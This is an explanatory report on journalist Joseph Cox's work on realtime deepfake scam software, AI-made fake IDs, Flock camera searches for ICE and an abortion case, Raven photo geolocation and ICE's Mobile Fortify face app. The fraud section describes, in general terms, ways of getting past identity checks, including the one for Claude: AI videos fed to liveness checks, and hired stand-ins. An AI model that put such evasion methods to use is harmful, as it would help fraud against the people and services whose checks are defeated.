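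In May 2026 Cox obtained Haotian AI, a realtime deepfake program that runs on a gaming laptop. He got it after weeks of dealing with the Chinese-language scammers who sell it, according to beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes how Cox watched his own face, with its stubble and the bags under its eyes, move on another man's body during a Microsoft Teams call. The face stayed intact when the man pinched his cheek, covered his nose and stroked his chin.

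Haotian AI costs $1,998 a year, plus $498 for a custom face, and its cryptocurrency wallets have received more than $4 million since October 2023, according to *崩老头”屹立在AI 风口之上* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Huxiu also reports nearly 2,000 buyers, but may have calculated that figure by dividing the wallets' receipts by the annual price, which gives almost exactly that number.

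Cox's call was a good test of whether the software could fool a person, but not of whether it could fool a bank. Huxiu reports that in April the sellers launched a service for getting past banks' face checks, but sellers of fraud tools exaggerate, as OnlyFake did.

A police case in the Chinese city of Jiaozhou is a much better measure of the problem than one journalist's call. Police broke up a group that bought people's names, ID numbers and photographs for less than two dollars a set, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). The group used AI to turn the photographs into videos of people blinking and moving their heads, and fed these to apps that expected a live camera. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts this way. The accounts were for social media and short-video services, and a bank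 may check more carefully.

AI also now plays a larger part in making the fake documents themselves. In January 2025, Indra wrote that generative AI could not yet produce a complete, consistent fake. By September 2026, Huxiu was reporting that OpenAI had found a Cambodian scam network making fake passports with ChatGPT, but it did not report how often the passports passed a check.

Chinese traders have built a business on getting customers past the identity check now used for Anthropic's AI model Claude, according to Antipov (2026) in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*. They use synthetic documents, but they also have a simpler method, which is to recruit real people to stand in as the account holders. A stand-in who uses his own passport has a genuine chip and a live face that matches it, so he can pass every check described here.

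## Using leaks, public records and company demonstrations to report on police AI

For his stories on the AI tools that police and immigration agents use, Cox has relied on search logs, leaked emails, government documents and the videos companies make to sell their products. He can't log in to a police database himself, the way he could try out a voice clone or a fake passport. He wrote some of these stories with his colleague Jason Koebler.

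### How police search Flock's cameras

Flock Safety sells automatic license plate readers to police departments and private customers. Its software uses machine learning to read plates and recognise features such as a car's colour and make. The network has more than 120,000 cameras, according to *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, a critique by Marlow (2026) for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

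Flock hired overseas freelancers through Upwork to help train that software by sorting images of vehicles and people in the United States. Slashdot's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers To Build Its Surveillance AI* reports this, quoting a 404 Media story that lists Cox as the contact for tips. Some of the workers were in the Philippines, Wilkins writes in Futurism. The evidence came from training material that Flock accidentally exposed. This material is a good record of the tasks Flock set, but it gives little indication of how much footage the workers saw.

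An officer can search his own department's cameras, those that other departments share with his, or a nationwide network called National Lookup. Departments join the network by letting its other members search their cameras. A national search requires a complete plate number, according to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), so an officer can't use it to find every red Toyota in the country.

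The officer must also give a reason for the search. Flock then saves the search in the audit log of every department whose cameras it covered, so a small town's log can contain searches from all over the country. An entry includes the reason and the number of cameras. On March 6, 2025, for example, police in Dallas ran searches with the reason "ICE+ERO", meaning the deportation branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The searches covered 77,771 devices in 6,674 networks.

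### Counting searches for ICE

Researchers who wanted to stay anonymous used a public-records request to get a log of searches from the police department in Danville, Illinois, and shared it with 404 Media. The log contained millions of searches from June 2024 to early May 2025. The researchers found more than 4,000 with immigration-related words in the reason field.

Koebler (2025) used this log to report, in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, that ICE was getting Flock data through local police, although the agency had no contract with the company. The Journalist's Resource's *Federal surveillance tools and tactics* credits the story to both Koebler and Cox. The reporters also confirmed several of the searches with the departments that ran them.

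The total is rough because it depends on what officers typed. The Missouri State Highway Patrol entered "immigration" for a search that it told 404 Media concerned a traffic stop with signs of human trafficking. In Palos Heights, Illinois, an officer on a federal drug task force entered "immigration violation", and his police chief did not know what the search was for.

Many other entries named Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a division of ICE that also investigates ordinary crimes. Police in Evanston, Illinois, said they had helped HSI look for a member of a retail theft ring, so that search was for ICE but not for immigration enforcement.

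The count also misses some searches. A keyword search won't find an officer who helps ICE but types only "investigation", or one whose search leaves out Danville's cameras. Since the story appeared, officers have had a reason to use vaguer words.

The change over time is better evidence than the total. The Barbed Wire (2025), a Texas news site, reviewed the same log and found 307 searches by Texas agencies with such keywords. Agencies ran 91 of them in the last seven months of 2024, nearly 70 percent for HSI. They ran the other 216 in about the first four months of 2025, and more than 83 percent of those gave immigration enforcement or something similar as the reason. The monthly rate rose about fourfold, and most searches now had a different purpose. Officers may have changed how they filled in the form, but probably not by enough to explain this.

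Danville's mayor told 404 Media that "what is being alleged is not happening". His police chief said the log did not show Danville's officers searching for ICE. Neither official addressed the finding that other departments had searched Danville's cameras. The finding mattered because Illinois bans the use of license plate data for immigration enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, did not respond.

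Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replied that working with federal agents was a local decision and that there was no "back door". He gave the example of police in Taylor, Michigan, who had worked with HSI on an online child sex trafficking case and arrested seven people. The example shows that not every search for HSI is about deportation.

His claim about local control did not hold up as well. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cites VPM News, an analyst at the federal firearms agency improperly used the Flock system in Richmond, Virginia, to help an immigration investigation. Richmond police then blocked federal access. In August 2025, Langley (2025) admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate. The company had run pilots with HSI and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), aimed at human trafficking and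 fentanyl, and had paused them. HSI, a division of ICE, had therefore dealt with Flock directly as well as through local police.

### The Texas abortion search

The same week as the ICE story, Cox and Koebler's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* reported on a single search. On May 9, 2025, an officer at the Johnson County Sheriff's Office looked for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". He searched a month of records from 83,345 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The entry appeared in the logs of two police departments in Washington and one in Illinois, so it was almost certainly genuine.

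Sheriff Adam King told the reporters that the woman had given herself an abortion and that her family feared she would bleed to death. He said the cameras had picked up her car in Dallas, but his office eventually reached her by other means. Cox and Koebler included the safety explanation near the top of their story.

Langley, whose main source was the sheriff, called the coverage "purposefully misleading". He wrote that the woman "was never under criminal investigation" and that deputies had treated her as a missing person.

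The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later obtained the police report and a sworn statement by the lead detective. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus" after the woman's partner reported her. They collected his evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said Texas law did not allow it. The abortion had taken place more than two weeks before the partner called, which makes the sheriff's account of an emergency hard to believe. Prosecutors later charged the partner over an alleged assault on her.

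The records don't settle why the sergeant ran the search. He wrote in his report that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. That would be a legitimate reason, though not the one the sheriff had given. However, he wrote the report on June 5, nearly a week after the story came out, and he mentioned a large amount of blood that the detective at the scene had not recorded. The Dallas Observer's *83,000 License Plate Cameras Later, North Texas Cops Exposed for Abortion Hunt* describes the search as an attempt to "find and prosecute" the woman, which goes further than the evidence. But the records do contradict Flock's and the sheriff's denials that there was any criminal investigation.

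### Flock changes its rules

Since January 2024, Flock had made out-of-state officers promise to follow an Illinois law against searching the state's cameras over abortion or immigration. The Johnson County search reached Illinois cameras anyway. In June 2025, Flock began blocking searches of Illinois cameras if the stated reason included a forbidden term, such as "abortion". The filter probably doesn't stop an officer who enters "welfare check" instead.

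Flock announced bigger changes in August 2026. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) explains that by the end of the year, police must enter a case code for every search, except in emergencies. They must also use a program that looks for abnormal searches and can lock an officer out. Cities can choose which types of offence outside agencies may search for. Flock also cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven.

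The case codes would not have stopped the Texas search, because the sergeant had already entered a case number. The offence filter would have worked only if he had chosen a category that the other city had blocked, and he could have chosen "missing person". Seven-day storage would have made more difference, because he could not have looked back over a month. But existing customers keep their current storage periods unless they change them.

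Marlow thought one of the changes might be an improvement but most of the others treated privacy as a public relations problem. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has led litigation over the cameras, said searches should require a judge's warrant, according to ABC11's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026). The activist group DeFlock counted more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off cameras since January. By July, Republicans in Congress had filed at least two bills to restrict the technology.

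Police have good reasons to want these cameras. Langley writes that in July 2026 Flock "detected over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars". The Texas case shows that detecting a car is different from finding a person. In May 2025 the company's claimed total of missing people located was just over 1,000, so it has either grown very fast or started counting differently. Even if only one in ten of the July missing-person detections led police to someone in danger, that would be 100 people in a month.

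Langley also reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but he counts only errors that people reported. More usefully, he says the new monitoring program has contributed to the arrests of several officers for alleged misuse.

ICE can still get Flock data through cooperative agreements covering more than 2,300 jurisdictions, whose police can search Flock and pass on what they find, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026).

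### Finding a house from a photo

Raven, formerly called GeoSpy, is an AI tool that uses what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. Its maker, Graylark Technologies, trained it on millions of images. At first it relied on outdoor clues such as architecture and soil. Cox's first story about it, in January 2025, had a headline warning that stalkers as well as police could use it.

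In early 2026, Cox reported that the Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought access. Emails showed that Miami-Dade had a model trained specifically for its county. The emails are firm evidence that the office bought access, but not of how much its deputies use it.

In October, Cox (2026) reported in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* that Raven could now identify a home from a picture of one room. Raven looks for distinctive features of the room and finds other pictures that probably show the same property, even if they were taken at another time. An ordinary reverse image search looks for copies of the same picture, so it is little use with a new photograph that nobody has posted online.

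Cox checked Graylark's promotional videos against property websites. In one video, a user uploads a photo of a washer and dryer and picks a region to search, and Raven points to a rental in Charlotte, North Carolina. Cox found an Airbnb listing with the same wording as Raven's top result and photographs of the same property. He traced a bathroom in another demonstration to a beach house listed on Vrbo. In a third case, Raven's pictures of a San Francisco home were identical to those on Zillow.

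This was a sensible check because it confirmed that the results were real listings. It could not measure the error rate because Graylark chose which searches to show. Many flats and hotel rooms also look alike, so a search through millions of them can produce false matches, as a search through millions of faces can.

A proper test would use photos from known addresses that Graylark had not picked, including homes never listed online. For the unlisted homes, the right answer is usually "no match", so a tool that always named a property would usually be wrong.

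Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, says Raven can help investigators in trafficking cases turn an unidentified room into "a location lead they can verify and pursue". This is a strong argument for the tool, because police may have a photo of a victim and no idea which city she is in. A list of ten possible rooms would help them greatly even if nine were wrong, but officers might act on a lead without verifying it.

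### Mobile Fortify

In June 2025, Cox revealed ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, in 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. He had seen leaked emails, including one ICE sent to everyone in its deportation branch. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app tries to identify the person from their face or fingerprints. The face search runs on a CBP system that normally checks travellers entering or leaving the country.

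The emails proved that ICE had Mobile Fortify and wanted officers to use it. A month later, Cox described the app's user manual in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The app returns a person's name, nationality and date of birth, and shows whether an immigration judge has ordered their removal. Clearview AI, a better-known tool, searches pictures from social media and the wider web, while Mobile Fortify can also draw on records that only the government may hold, as FlowingData (2025) notes, quoting Cox's story.

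Other sources have since reported on the app's scale. Officers had used it more than 100,000 times, according to court documents reported by Mother Jones and cited by The Journalist's Resource. The databases behind it contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), though a single scan may not search all of them.

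The best evidence of errors comes from an immigration raid in Oregon, which the AI Incident Database (2026) dates to about October 2025. Officers scanned a detained woman with ICE's facial recognition app, which returned two different names, both wrong. Cox obtained a CBP official's testimony about it for 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The testimony is stronger evidence than an opponent's complaint would be because it came from the government's side.

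ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" answer on immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The Oregon case disproves this, because the app identified one woman as two different people, but it doesn't show how often the app is wrong. If only one scan in 1,000 gave a wrong name, 100,000 scans would have produced about 100 wrong names, and most would never have reached a reporter.

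DHS describes the app as a way to "determine or verify" the identities of people its officers stop, but it cannot verify them, according to WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. The department does need a way to identify people, who may carry no papers or false ones, and a correct match could quickly clear a citizen. But this benefit depends on officers treating the match as a lead. ICE instead wants the app's result to take precedence over a birth certificate, while Langley tells police to treat Flock's alerts as leads.

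404 Media reported that the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to the department with concerns about accuracy because ICE had begun using the app during beta testing. Lawmakers later proposed a first bill against the app. Illinois has sued and objects that DHS keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens, according to Biometric Update. Plaintiffs in a Maine class action allege that agents used such tools to identify people observing them. In a July complaint, the privacy group EPIC (2026) also says that the government rescinded a 2023 directive on face recognition.

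ICE has also been extending facial recognition to local police. In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026), Cox used public-records requests to report on a second app, which would let local officers check immigration status. The plan covered more than 1,200 departments in 32 states, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Nate Wessler of the ACLU objected that local police had no training for immigration decisions. Two weeks after Cox's story, Anderson reported for NPR that some departments already had the app, in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

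In July 404 Media also published a leaked list of ICE's surveillance tools, including phone location data and social media monitoring. The 12-page list dates from May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*. ICE began using Mobile Fortify a year later, so the list is already out of date.
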